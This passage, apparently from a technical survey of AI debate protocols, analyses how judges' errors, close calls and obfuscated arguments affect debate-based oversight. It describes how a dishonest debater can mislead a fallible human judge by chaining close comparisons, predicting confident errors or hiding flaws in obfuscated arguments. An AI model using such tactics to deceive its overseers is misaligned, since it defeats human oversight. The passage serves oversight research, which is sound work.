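1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or accepts Alice's values.
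3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for this gate and for its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If Alice's result is false, she can't make every gate consistent with its inputs, so an honest Bob can always name an inconsistent gate. If her result is true and she reports every value correctly, Bob can't find one. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

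The main theorem is that a judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly with a number of readings proportional to log n. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a power of n if it gets a hint. The hint may depend only on the input's length, and its own length must also be bounded by a power of n.

To show that every problem in this class needs so few readings, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from Irving and colleagues' result that debate can decide anything in PSPACE with a judge who does a moderate amount of computation. They then apply cross-examination to the judge's computation, written as a circuit with m gates. Alice also carries out this computation and writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a faulty one. With this method, log₂(m) + 3 readings are enough. Since m is bounded by a power of n, log₂(m) is at most a constant times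 log₂ n.

For the converse, suppose that a · log₂ n readings always suffice, for some constant a. The judge can then reach fewer than nᵃ positions, so the debaters can omit every round that the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of moderate length. A table that lists which bit to read next after each possible series of results describes the judge completely and can serve as the hint.

Nobody knows whether some practical problems need many more readings than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs at least log₂ n + 6 readings would show that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for any explicitly described problem is about 5n gates, so even this small increase would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

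### The price of few readings

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires around 20 readings, however complex the problem. If a person reads the bits and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error in 20 readings is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Twenty is the lower end of what the theorem allows. If the judge's own computation takes n³ gates, the bound for a million bits is 63 readings, and the chance of an error rises to 47%.

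The harm an error does depends on who is lying. If all of Alice's values are correct, misreading the gate's number only sends the judge to another correct gate. She can then lose only through an error in the last three readings, which has a 3% chance of happening. If Alice has falsified one gate, a misread number will almost always send the judge to a gate where her values are consistent, and she wins.

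With fresh errors at a rate of 1%, the judge can read each of the 20 bits three times and take the majority, which lowers the chance of any error to 0.6% but takes 60 readings. An error-correcting code needs fewer. When Alice is lying, an honest Bob is in effect sending the judge the number of the faulty gate over a noisy line, where the noise is the judge's misreadings. Using a standard code, Bob can add five check bits to the 20-bit number so that the judge can correct any single misreading. The total of 25 bits matches the number of questions needed to find one of a million objects with one lie. The chance of two or more misreadings among the 25 bits is 2.6%.

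The error rate may also rise when the judge sees less of the debate. Irving and colleagues worried that people who see only a few statements of a long debate at a time might be weaker or more error-prone judges, although such judges are still powerful in theory. If reading out of context raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one error in 20 readings would rise from 18% to 64%.

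The theorems in *Debate is efficient with your time* assume that the judge reads every bit correctly and that a known rule determines whether a gate is right. In a debate about a contract or a scientific study, the final check is a human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how questions about human values would change the number of readings. Check bits can make sure that the judge looks at the step Bob named, but they can't correct an error in how the judge evaluates it.

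## Judges who err only on close questions

Judges often go wrong because a question is close. Someone who can't say which of two similar essays is better may still easily tell a good essay from a poor one. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) model this in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*. Every item has a value, and a judge compares two items at a time. If the values differ by more than a threshold δ, the judge picks the better item. Otherwise the judge may pick either, and any guarantee has to hold even if an opponent makes the choice.

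This model allows wrong answers only on close questions but, unlike the search games, doesn't limit their number. Repeating a close question doesn't help, and if all the items are within δ of each other, no amount of questioning will reveal the best one. The aim is therefore to find an item within a small multiple of δ of the best.

The threshold comes from psychology. In the 19th century, Weber and Fechner studied the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest difference between two physical stimuli that a person can reliably detect. It is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus, so a person who can't distinguish weights of 100 and 105 grams can't distinguish 1,000 and 1,050 grams either. On a logarithmic scale, this proportion becomes a fixed distance, δ. Thurstone later extended the idea to abstract qualities.

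Asking more people doesn't help if they all have the same threshold. *The Importance of Being Expert* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two tasks for paid online workers. Most people can see that a picture with 180 dots has fewer than one with 200, so a majority vote works. But a majority vote doesn't help with whether a certain $114,000 Mercedes costs more than a $100,000 BMW, because few people know. In the paper's model, experts have a smaller threshold, and no number of non-experts can replace an expert.

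### How a knockout adds up errors

A natural way to find the best item recursively is to find the best in each half and compare the two. Repeating this within each half gives a knockout tournament. Suppose a club is choosing among eight poster designs worth 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, and δ is one point. If every close call goes the wrong way, the tournament runs as follows.

| Round | Matches | Winners |
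|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 v 2, 1 v 1, 0 v 0, 0 v 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 v 1, 0 v 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 v 0 | 0 |

The club ends up with a worthless design, even though the judge never chose a design over one that was more than a point better. Each round can lower the value of the best remaining design by up to δ. With 2²⁰ designs there are twenty rounds, so the winner can be as much as 20δ worse than the best design. If the judge can't detect differences of up to 5%, the best design can be worth about 2.7 times (1.05²⁰) as much as the winner.

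Some methods do much worse. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly compares neighbours in a list and swaps any that are in the wrong order. Ajtai and colleagues consider a list in exactly the wrong order, with neighbours δ apart. Every comparison is then a close call, so the judge may leave the list unchanged. In a list of a thousand items, the worst would then stay in first place, even though it is 999δ below the best.

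### Comparing every pair

If the judge compares every pair of items, the item with the most wins is at most 2δ worse than the best. To see why, suppose A is more than 2δ better than B. Any item that B beats is at most δ better than B, so it is more than δ worse than A, and A beats it too. A also beats B, so A has at least one more win than B, and B can't have the most.

In the poster example, the best design beats at least the six designs worth 1 or 0. A design worth 0 has at most five wins, because it always loses to the designs worth 3 and 2. A design worth 1 can tie for first place with six wins, so a shortfall of 2δ is possible.

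No deterministic method can guarantee a shortfall of less than 2δ. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the method picks A, the values could be 0 for A, δ for B and 2δ for C, and by symmetry the same problem arises if it picks B or C. Choosing one of the three at random reduces the average shortfall to δ, but *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) shows that for larger sets even a randomised method can be 2δ short nearly half the time.

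The 20δ and 2δ bounds both follow from the length of a chain of comparisons. If the judge prefers A to B, then A is at most δ worse than B. If the judge also prefers B to C, then A is at most 2δ worse than C. In a knockout, the chain from the winner to the best item can have twenty comparisons. When the judge compares every pair, the item with the most wins has beaten every other item either directly or through one intermediary, because an item that had beaten both the winner and everything the winner beat would have more wins.

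### Fewer comparisons, same accuracy

For 2²⁰ items, comparing every pair takes about 550 billion comparisons, whereas a knockout takes about a million. Ajtai and colleagues describe a deterministic method that guarantees 2δ with at most 2n^(3/2) comparisons, or about 2.1 billion here. It picks any √n items, compares every pair of them, then compares the one with the most wins against all remaining items and drops those that lose to it. It repeats this until about √n items are left, then compares every pair of those.

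The best item may drop out, but only by losing to an item at most δ worse. Every item that stays in has beaten that same item and so is at most δ worse than it. The method's final pick is therefore within 2δ of the best.

Any deterministic method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of n^(4/3) comparisons, or about 107 million for 2²⁰ items, ignoring constant factors. The proof uses an opponent who always declares the item with fewer wins so far the winner. Items then accumulate wins slowly, and an item needs many wins to be linked to every other item by a chain of at most two links. If the chain from the chosen item to some other item has three or more links, the opponent can choose values that fit every answer and put that other item at least 3δ above the chosen one.

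Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026) write in *A King for Almost Everyone* that the gap between n^(4/3) and n^(3/2) has been open for over two decades. They prove that on the order of n^(4/3) comparisons are enough to find an item with chains of at most two links to, say, 99% of the others. But the best item may be in the remaining 1%, in which case the item found may be far worse.

The number of comparisons needed falls quickly as the accepted error grows. Ajtai and colleagues' deterministic method uses a number of comparisons proportional to n and falls short by at most δ log₂ log₂ n, which is about 4.3δ for 2²⁰ items. No deterministic method with so few comparisons can improve on this by more than a constant multiple of δ.

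### What random choices gain

Randomisation achieves the 2δ bound with almost as few comparisons as a knockout, provided the opponent fixes all the judge's answers before the random choices begin. Acharya and colleagues' *quick-select* picks an item at random, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats this until one item is left. The result is always within 2δ of the best, for the same reason as in the deterministic method. When the answers are fixed in advance, a random item beats half of the others on average, so quick-select needs fewer than 2n comparisons on average.

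An opponent who can decide each answer as the question comes up can force the method to compare every pair. If all items have the same value, the opponent can declare that every randomly picked item loses to all the others, so each pass removes only one item.

Acharya and colleagues also handled this opponent. If a series of passes removes fewer than a third of the items, their method pairs the remaining ones at random many times and keeps those that win more than three quarters of their matches. The method reaches 2δ with probability 1 − ε using on the order of n log(1/ε) comparisons, which answers a question that Ajtai and colleagues left open.

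| Method | Comparisons for 2²⁰ items | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 1 million | 20δ |
| Every pair | 550 billion | 2δ |
| Groups of √n (Ajtai and colleagues) | at most 2.1 billion | 2δ |
| Quick-select, answers fixed in advance (Acharya and colleagues) | under 2.1 million on average | 2δ |

Shuffling the items isn't enough to keep the loss small. Suppose the judge compares the first two items in a shuffled list, then the winner with the third, and so on. If each level of quality is much more common than the level above it, the last item of a lower level will probably appear after the last item of a higher one. The opponent can then make the current winner lose to a slightly worse item many times in a row. Acharya and colleagues show that the loss can reach almost log n/log log n times δ, with probability approaching one as n grows.

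*Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparators* (Trevisan, 2023) gives a randomised method that sorts a whole list with on the order of n log² n comparisons. With high probability, it puts two items in the wrong order only if they are within 4δ of each other, even if the opponent adapts. If the questions must be asked in d batches, the paper's deterministic methods can err by up to 2dδ, because each batch can add 2δ. *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021) shows that finding a single good item in two batches takes at least on the order of n^(4/3) comparisons, however large an error one accepts.

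In *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021), Addanki, Galhotra and Saha define closeness as a ratio, as Weber and Fechner did. If the judge can err only when two values are within a factor of 1 + μ, their randomised method with high probability finds an item within a factor of (1 + μ)³ of the best. If μ is 5%, that means the best item is worth at most 16% more than the chosen one.

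### Close calls in a debate

Suppose Alice and Bob debate which of 2²⁰ designs is best, and M is a knockout tournament. Alice names design X and states the winner of every match, and Bob can ask the judge to decide any one match. If the judge's close calls form the chain described above, Alice's stated winners all match the judge's answers, so Bob can't win. The debate yields M(H), which is X, but X is 20δ worse than the best design.

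The judge would rarely favour the worse design in all twenty close calls by chance. But if Alice chooses the pairings, she can look through the many possible pairs among a million designs for close ones on which the judge will make this mistake, and arrange the tournament around them.

A different set of rules limits the damage to 2δ with at most two questions to the judge. Alice names X, and Bob names a rival, Y. Alice must then either claim that the judge prefers X to Y, or name a third design, Z, and claim that the judge prefers X to Z and Z to Y. If Y is better than X by more than 2δ, Alice loses whichever Z she names. Either Z is better than X by more than δ or Y is better than Z by more than δ, so the judge correctly rejects at least one of her two claims.

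An honest Alice can always win under these rules if the judge's answers are fixed, because the design with the most wins has a chain of at most two links to every rival. She can find a suitable design without predicting the judge's answer for every pair. Quick-select needs only about two million predictions, and the Z she needs is the design that eliminated Y. But if Bob's arguments can sway the judge on close pairs during the debate, her predictions may be wrong and she may lose. Even then, a dishonest Alice can't defend a design that is more than 2δ short.

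More generally, a chain of k comparisons can hide a difference of at most kδ. If Alice's claim is off by more than that, at least one comparison isn't close, and an honest Bob can point to it. If the claim is off by less, every comparison may be too close for the judge to get right.

Suppose a bakery has changed its recipe twenty times, and each change has made the bread worse by 0.9δ. Alice claims that the bread is as good as ever and splits this into twenty claims, one for each change, that the new version is as good as the one before. The judge may accept all twenty, although the bread is now 18δ worse. Bob can't rely on the judge to reject any one of these claims, but the judge would immediately notice the difference between the first loaf and the last. The rules therefore have to let Bob ask for that comparison.

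Yes-or-no questions can also be close when the answer depends on a cut-off. In the caffeine review, a study's flaw may be on the borderline of what counts as clear. If M requires every answer to be "yes", as for the club's accounts, Bob needs only one such question and no chain. An argument is safe from close calls only if its conclusion stays the same whichever way the judge decides them.

### Confident errors

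The threshold model assumes that judges don't make confident errors on questions that aren't close, such as the judge's misreading of the date on the club's receipt. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues note that people also err because they lack information or have personal biases. These errors can occur even when the items' values are far apart.

Raising δ to cover the judge's worst error keeps the model technically valid but makes the guarantee useless. The methods don't take δ as an input, but their guarantee is a multiple of it. If the judge sometimes prefers a terrible design to an excellent one, δ has to be as large as the difference between them, and a result within 2δ of the best could be any design at all.

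Even very rare confident errors can undermine the two-question debate, just as they undermined the pointing design for the ledger. Suppose Y is the only design more than 2δ better than X, and nearly all the others are clearly worse than X. A dishonest Alice who can predict the judge's persistent errors needs to find only one poor design that the judge prefers to Y. If such errors are as rare as in the ledger, one in a million, her chance of finding one is again about 65%. If there are three designs as good as Y, Bob can name whichever one she has no answer to, so she needs an answer to all three, and her chance falls to about 27%.

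*Robust Max Selection* (2024) replaces the threshold with a limit on the number of items that cause errors. Up to k of the n items are corrupted, and any comparison that involves one of them may be wrong, however large the difference. On the order of nk comparisons are enough to produce a shortlist of 2k + 1 items that includes the best uncorrupted one. With one corrupted item, the shortlist has three places, and all three are needed if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The best uncorrupted item is B if A is corrupted, C if B is corrupted, and A if C is corrupted, and the judge's answers fit all three cases equally well.

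## How many wrong leaves overturn a recursive verdict

A judge can be confidently wrong about some leaves while the full computation, M(H), still gives the right verdict. How many errors the verdict can survive depends on the rule that combines the answers. Every tree of sub-questions has a smallest number of leaves that the judge would have to get wrong to turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Researchers who write game-playing programs call this count the *conspiracy number*, the fewest leaves that must change for the root to take a particular value. McAllester introduced it in 1988 (Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2016, *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search*).

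### Counting the errors

Under the club's rule that every part must be correct, one wrong answer about a leaf overturns a true claim, however many leaves there are. If the claim is false, the judge has to overlook every false leaf to accept it, so the number of wrong answers needed equals the number of false leaves.

Other arguments alternate between two rules. A chess player who claims a forced win is claiming that some move works against every reply, that after each reply some further move works, and so on. One true branch is enough at a "some" level, but all branches must be true at an "every" level. With two branches at each breakdown and a depth of 20, such a tree has 1,048,576 leaves. A complete winning line includes one branch at each of the ten "some" levels and both branches at each of the ten "every" levels, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, the square root of the total. *Learning to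 Play* (2026) gives the same square-root rule for game trees in general, where a program has to examine at least 1,000 of a million leaves to determine the value of the root.

Suppose the honest side has only one winning line, so that these 1,024 leaves are true and all the others are false. One error among the 1,024 then overturns the verdict, because the honest side has no other winning move. If all the leaves are true, the honest side has a second winning branch at each "some" level. The errors have to block both branches at each "some" level but only one at each "every" level, so overturning the verdict takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 errors. If only five of the ten "some" levels have a second winning branch, it takes 2⁵ = 32.

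*Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority* (Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, 2013) studies trees in which each answer is the majority of three sub-answers. A tree of depth d has 3^d leaves. If all the leaves would agree without errors, overturning the verdict requires reversing two of the three sub-answers at the top, two of the three below each of those, and so on, which takes at least 2^d wrong leaves. At depth 12, that is 4,096 out of 531,441, or less than 0.8%. Overturning a single majority vote over all the leaves would take 265,721 wrong leaves.

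But if every vote in the tree is split two to one, a single wrong leaf can overturn the verdict. It reverses the vote above it, which reverses the next vote, and so on up to the root. Magniez and colleagues use these split trees as their hard cases. At depth 12, the leaves on the winning side outnumber the others by exactly one, and 4,096 of the leaves could each overturn the verdict alone.

| Tree in which the claim is true | Leaves | Errors needed at best | Errors needed at worst |
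|---|---|---|---|
| Every part must be true, depth 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating "some" and "every", depth 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Nested majorities of three, depth 12 | 531,441 | 4,096 | 1 |

These counts assume that the errors fall where they do the most damage. If each leaf is independently wrong with probability p and all the right answers agree, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. *Volatility of Boolean functions* (2015) applies this formula level by level. An error rate of 10% at the leaves becomes 2.8% one level up and 0.23% two levels up. Even a 45% error rate falls below 0.1% after eight levels. At depth 12, a judge with a 10% error rate gets about 53,000 leaves wrong. That is thirteen times as many as an opponent would need to overturn the verdict, but the verdict is still almost certain to be right.

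Random errors do much more harm when the votes are split. A two-to-one vote comes out wrong if both sub-answers on the winning side are wrong, or if only one of them is wrong and the third sub-answer is right. The probability is p² + 2p(1 − p)², so an error rate of 10% grows to 17% after one level of voting and 27% after two, and eventually approaches 50%. Nesting therefore amplifies the margin among the leaves, which is almost zero when every vote in the tree is close.

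It also matters whether an opponent has to choose the leaves in advance. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) deals with players who toss a coin together by each contributing a bit, which a rule combines into one result. Some of the players cheat. Ben-Or and Linial devised a rule in 1985 under which q cheats among n players can sway the result with probability at most about q/n^0.63. For 531,441 players, n^0.63 is 4,096, the same number as for the nested majorities, so 41 cheats can sway about 1% of the tosses. They can do so because the honest players' bits are random, which makes many votes close. This limit applies because the cheats are fixed before anyone tosses.

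### Weighing the answers

Since the same kind of tree can need one error or a thousand, the number of wrong leaves is a poor measure of a verdict's safety. Li and colleagues use *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which gives some answers more weight than others. Take a rule that combines n yes-or-no answers, and a particular list of answers. A *sensitive block* is any set of answers whose joint reversal changes the result. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for each answer i the weights of all the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that the blocks can have:

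ρ = max Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing i, for every answer i.

The weights describe the most damaging pattern of errors. If each answer may be wrong with probability at most p, an opponent can reverse the answers in block B with probability p·w_B, and so change the result with probability pρ, as long as pρ is no more than 1. When the majority of three "yes" answers decides the result, each pair is a sensitive block. Each answer belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of ½, and ρ is 1.5. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, the majority can be wrong up to 7.5% of the time. Independent errors at the same rate would make it wrong only 0.7% of the time, because two answers would rarely be wrong together.

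The same number is also the solution of a second problem, the *dual*, which puts weights on the answers instead of the blocks. Give each answer i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that the answers can have:

ρ = min Σ t_i, subject to Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the answers in B, for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing and the second as hitting. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the first would give the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and the second would give the smallest number of answers needed to include at least one from every sensitive block. The two results are equal when the weights can be fractions.

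If the verdict requires all n answers to be "yes", and they are, each answer is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is n. Li and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote in which two thirds of the answers are "yes". Changing the result requires reversing a sixth of all the answers, or a quarter of the "yes" answers, so ρ is 4.

Their running example is an AI system that defends a statistical assumption in a research paper. The assumption counts as justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. With 99 papers, ρ is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of errors it would take to lose the majority:

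| "Yes" answers out of 99 | Errors needed | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

For the alternating tree as a whole, ρ is 1,024 in both extreme cases. If the honest side has one winning line, each of its 1,024 leaves has a weight of 1. If all 1,048,576 leaves are true, each can have a weight of 1/1,024, since every sensitive block contains at least 1,024 of them. One error in the first case and 1,024 errors in the second carry the same share of the total weight. (*How to Avoid Debate* makes the stricter assumption that the output survives any change to a share ε of the answers, which amounts to giving all answers equal weight and keeps ρ at or below 1/ε.)

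### Drawing a sub-question by weight

Li and colleagues use the weights to decide which part of Alice's argument Bob should examine. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining answers, a depth d and an upper limit for ρ. Alice answers the original question, and each level then proceeds as follows.

1. Alice breaks the current question into q sub-questions and answers each of them. If these answers don't combine to the answer she has already given, she loses.
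2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her stated answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-question at random, picking the i-th with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. The debate continues with that sub-question and Alice's answer to it. After d breakdowns, the judge answers the leaf, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

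If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Bob draws one of those 66. If she says 50 do, each of the 50 is decisive. With a limit of 4, she loses immediately, even if she is right. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction for questions that rest on fuzzy human judgement.

An honest Alice always wins if she can find a breakdown within the limit and answer its sub-questions as the judge would. With 99 sub-questions at each of five levels, she gives 495 answers in a debate, although the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves.

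A dishonest Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). Suppose her answer to the current question is false, and let B be the set of her false sub-answers. Correcting them would change the combined result from her answer to the true one, so B is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-answers add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a falsehood one level down, where the same argument applies. With probability at least ρ^(−d), she either breaks a rule on the way or is still defending a falsehood at the leaf, where the judge rules against her.

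For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this probability is 1 in 1,024. Since an honest Alice never loses before an infallible judge, one lost debate is enough to reject her claim. About 4,700 debates, each with one question to the judge, expose a false claim with 99% probability. Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, even if he doesn't know which of them are false.

### Why no protocol needs far fewer questions

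Li and colleagues also prove that this number of questions is close to the minimum for protocols that learn about the judge only by asking questions. They treat Bob and the verifier as a single checker who sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers and may talk to Alice. Suppose the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every breakdown, and no two leaves ask the same question. A checker who must be right with probability at least 1 − δ then needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and δ = 1%, the checker needs at least 1,004 questions.

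The proof constructs a second judge who leads to the opposite verdict but is hard to tell apart from the first. For nested rules, the sensitivities multiply, so the block weights for the whole tree can add up to at least ρ^d. If we pick a block at random with probability proportional to its weight, each leaf belongs to that block with probability at most ρ^(−d). If the checker asks m questions, then on average at most m·ρ^(−d) of them are about leaves in the chosen block, and for at least one block the expected number is no higher than this average. The second judge differs from the first on exactly that block, which reverses the verdict, but the checker encounters a difference with probability at most m·ρ^(−d).

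Nested majorities with unanimous leaves give an easy check of the multiplication. Each vote has ρ = 1.5, so twelve levels give 1.5¹², or about 130. Counting leaves gives the same ratio, since the 4,096 errors that overturn the verdict are about 1 in 130 of the 531,441 leaves.

The leaves have to be different because if all the leaves of an "every part must be true" rule were the same question, one answer would settle them all. The bound also counts Bob's questions about how the judge would answer, so it doesn't apply to a Bob who already knows where the mistake is. In the pointing design for the ledger, such a Bob needed to ask the judge only one question.

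### How much weight the judge's errors need

Li and colleagues' proof assumes a judge who cannot be wrong, but it also yields a limit on the damage that a fallible judge can do, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. Imagine an Alice who gives the judge's answers everywhere in the tree, and let an infallible judge decide the leaf. If M(H) is false, this Alice is defending a false claim, so with probability at least ρ^(−d) Bob's draws lead to a leaf where she is wrong. Those are exactly the leaves where the real judge is wrong. Wrong leaves that overturn the verdict must therefore carry at least ρ^(−d) of the sampling weight, meaning the probability that Bob's draws end at one of them. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, they must carry at least 1 in 1,024. If they carry less, M(H) is true. (The argument requires ρ to stay within the limit when the judge's answers, errors included, take the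 place of Alice's.)

The errors can be much rarer as a share of all leaves. In a tree with 99 sub-questions at each of five levels, where two thirds of the answers support each majority, 17⁵ or about 1.4 million wrong leaves can overturn the verdict. They make up 0.015% of the 9.5 billion leaves, but Bob's sampling reaches one of them with a probability of about 1 in 880 because he draws only from the answers that support Alice's claim.

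A developer could test the judge by drawing leaves the way Bob does and having experts check the judge's answers. If the experts found no errors in about 3,070 leaves, the developer could be 95% confident that errors carry less than 1 in 1,024 of the weight. At depth 10, the limit drops to about one in a million, and the same test would take more than three million leaves.

This test covers only one breakdown, but the limit has to hold for every breakdown Alice might offer. Suppose the judge's errors have total weight w for the breakdown she chooses and the answers she states. In a single debate, she ends up defending a false leaf with probability at least ρ^(−d), but the judge may fail to notice with probability up to w. The guaranteed chance of catching her therefore drops to ρ^(−d) − w. A false claim can have many breakdowns that satisfy the rules, and Alice needs only one in which w is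 large enough. If one breakdown in 10,000 has a large enough w and Alice can examine 10,000 at random, she has a 63% chance of finding one.

An honest Alice can use the same freedom to find a breakdown in which M(H) is true. She also has to anticipate the judge's remaining errors. In a nested majority, she can concede a leaf the judge will get wrong and still win the vote above it. If she instead insists on the true answer at that leaf and Bob draws it, she loses.

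If the judge's errors are fresh on each answer, a single loss no longer proves that Alice is lying. Over 4,700 debates, a judge who errs 1% of the time would rule against an honest Alice about 47 times, and a false claim might add fewer than five losses. Putting several answers to a vote at each leaf solves this. Even at an error rate of 30%, an average of about 40 answers per leaf keeps the chance of any wrong result in 4,700 debates below 1%.

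### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob draws at random because he may be facing an obfuscated argument, whose flaw he cannot find. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments when human debaters and judges tried debate on physics questions.

The recipe starts with an answer that may or may not be true. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. The debater doesn't have to know which assumptions are false.

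Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, to illustrate the problem. A dishonest Alice claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. Bob can prove that a factor exists, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. But to say which of her two claims is false, he would have to find out where the factor lies, and doing this repeatedly would factor the number.

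When an honest argument is complicated, the judge may see little difference between the debaters. One honest tree from the experiments had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. At the leaves, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

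They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if it were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to make it wrong. The quantity ρ^d makes this condition precise. Limiting ρ is of little use without also limiting the depth d. For example, each of Alice's splits of RSA-2048 has a ρ of only 2, which is within a limit of 4, but she can repeat the halving about a thousand times, and the guaranteed chance of catching her then falls to about 1 in 2^1,000.

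### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice rather than Bob looks for mistakes. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. At the leaf, the judge's answer shows how far off Bob was. Alice earns a reward proportional to his error if she named the right direction and loses the same amount if she didn't. At each earlier level, a similar reward depends on whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one. The rewards grow as the debate goes deeper, so catching Bob's error late outweighs Alice's earlier losses.

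Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among q, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each sub-claim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q, so she earns very little. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1/q².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any Alice there is a Bob whose estimates she can't tell from the truth on average. Bob needs not much more computation than Alice, but the amount grows exponentially with q, so each breakdown can have only a few sub-claims. The proof builds his estimates step by step by playing Alice against herself. Every step requires knowing the truth, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train him.

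A dishonest Bob could try to defeat a true claim by doubting each of many sub-claims a little. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. In the main theorem, an argument is stable if shifting every sub-claim's probability by less than a chosen margin shifts the conclusion's probability by less than half that margin. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument in which someone who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability should believe the conclusion with 95%.

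Li and colleagues describe stability as equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, but the two definitions treat correlated errors differently. The 2025 definition of stability limits the change in each probability even when earlier sub-claims have turned out false, so with a margin of 5%, the probability that two sub-claims both flip is at most 0.25%. Fractional block sensitivity also covers the case where both are wrong 5% of the time and always together, which is closer to a judge who misreads every date.

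Voting can make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace each question to the judge with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. This method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Each piece of evidence has to point to the truth with high probability, whatever the judge says about the others. The number of pieces needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

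If the pieces of evidence are not independent, the new computation can give a different verdict from the original one, and a false claim may win. Neither the protocol nor more questions of the same kind to the judge can detect this, so someone has to know how the evidence was produced. Without voting, a lack of stability doesn't help a dishonest Alice; it only means that an honest Alice loses her guarantee. But when voting provides the stability, safety depends on the evidence being independent.

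Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving also leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

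### What the two protocols guarantee

| | Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) | Sensitivity-limited debate (Li and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sub-question | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Bob's task | Give estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth | Calculate weights from Alice's breakdown |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over a distribution of questions | On every question |
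| Bob's winning strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | Is the same against every Alice |

In the 2025 protocol, Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. If honest arguments are nearly always stable and Alice knows the answers to her sub-claims, her error rate ends up at most four times the stability margin, so a margin of 1% allows errors on up to 4% of questions. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions these are, so they could all belong to one important topic.

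The 2026 protocol has no such exceptions. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But Bob's guaranteed probability of catching a lie in a single debate is only ρ^(−d), so the protocol has to run many times. The 2025 protocol has a similar drawback, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play shrinks as the problem grows. Both need far fewer debates than the tree has leaves, and both can reject a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it.

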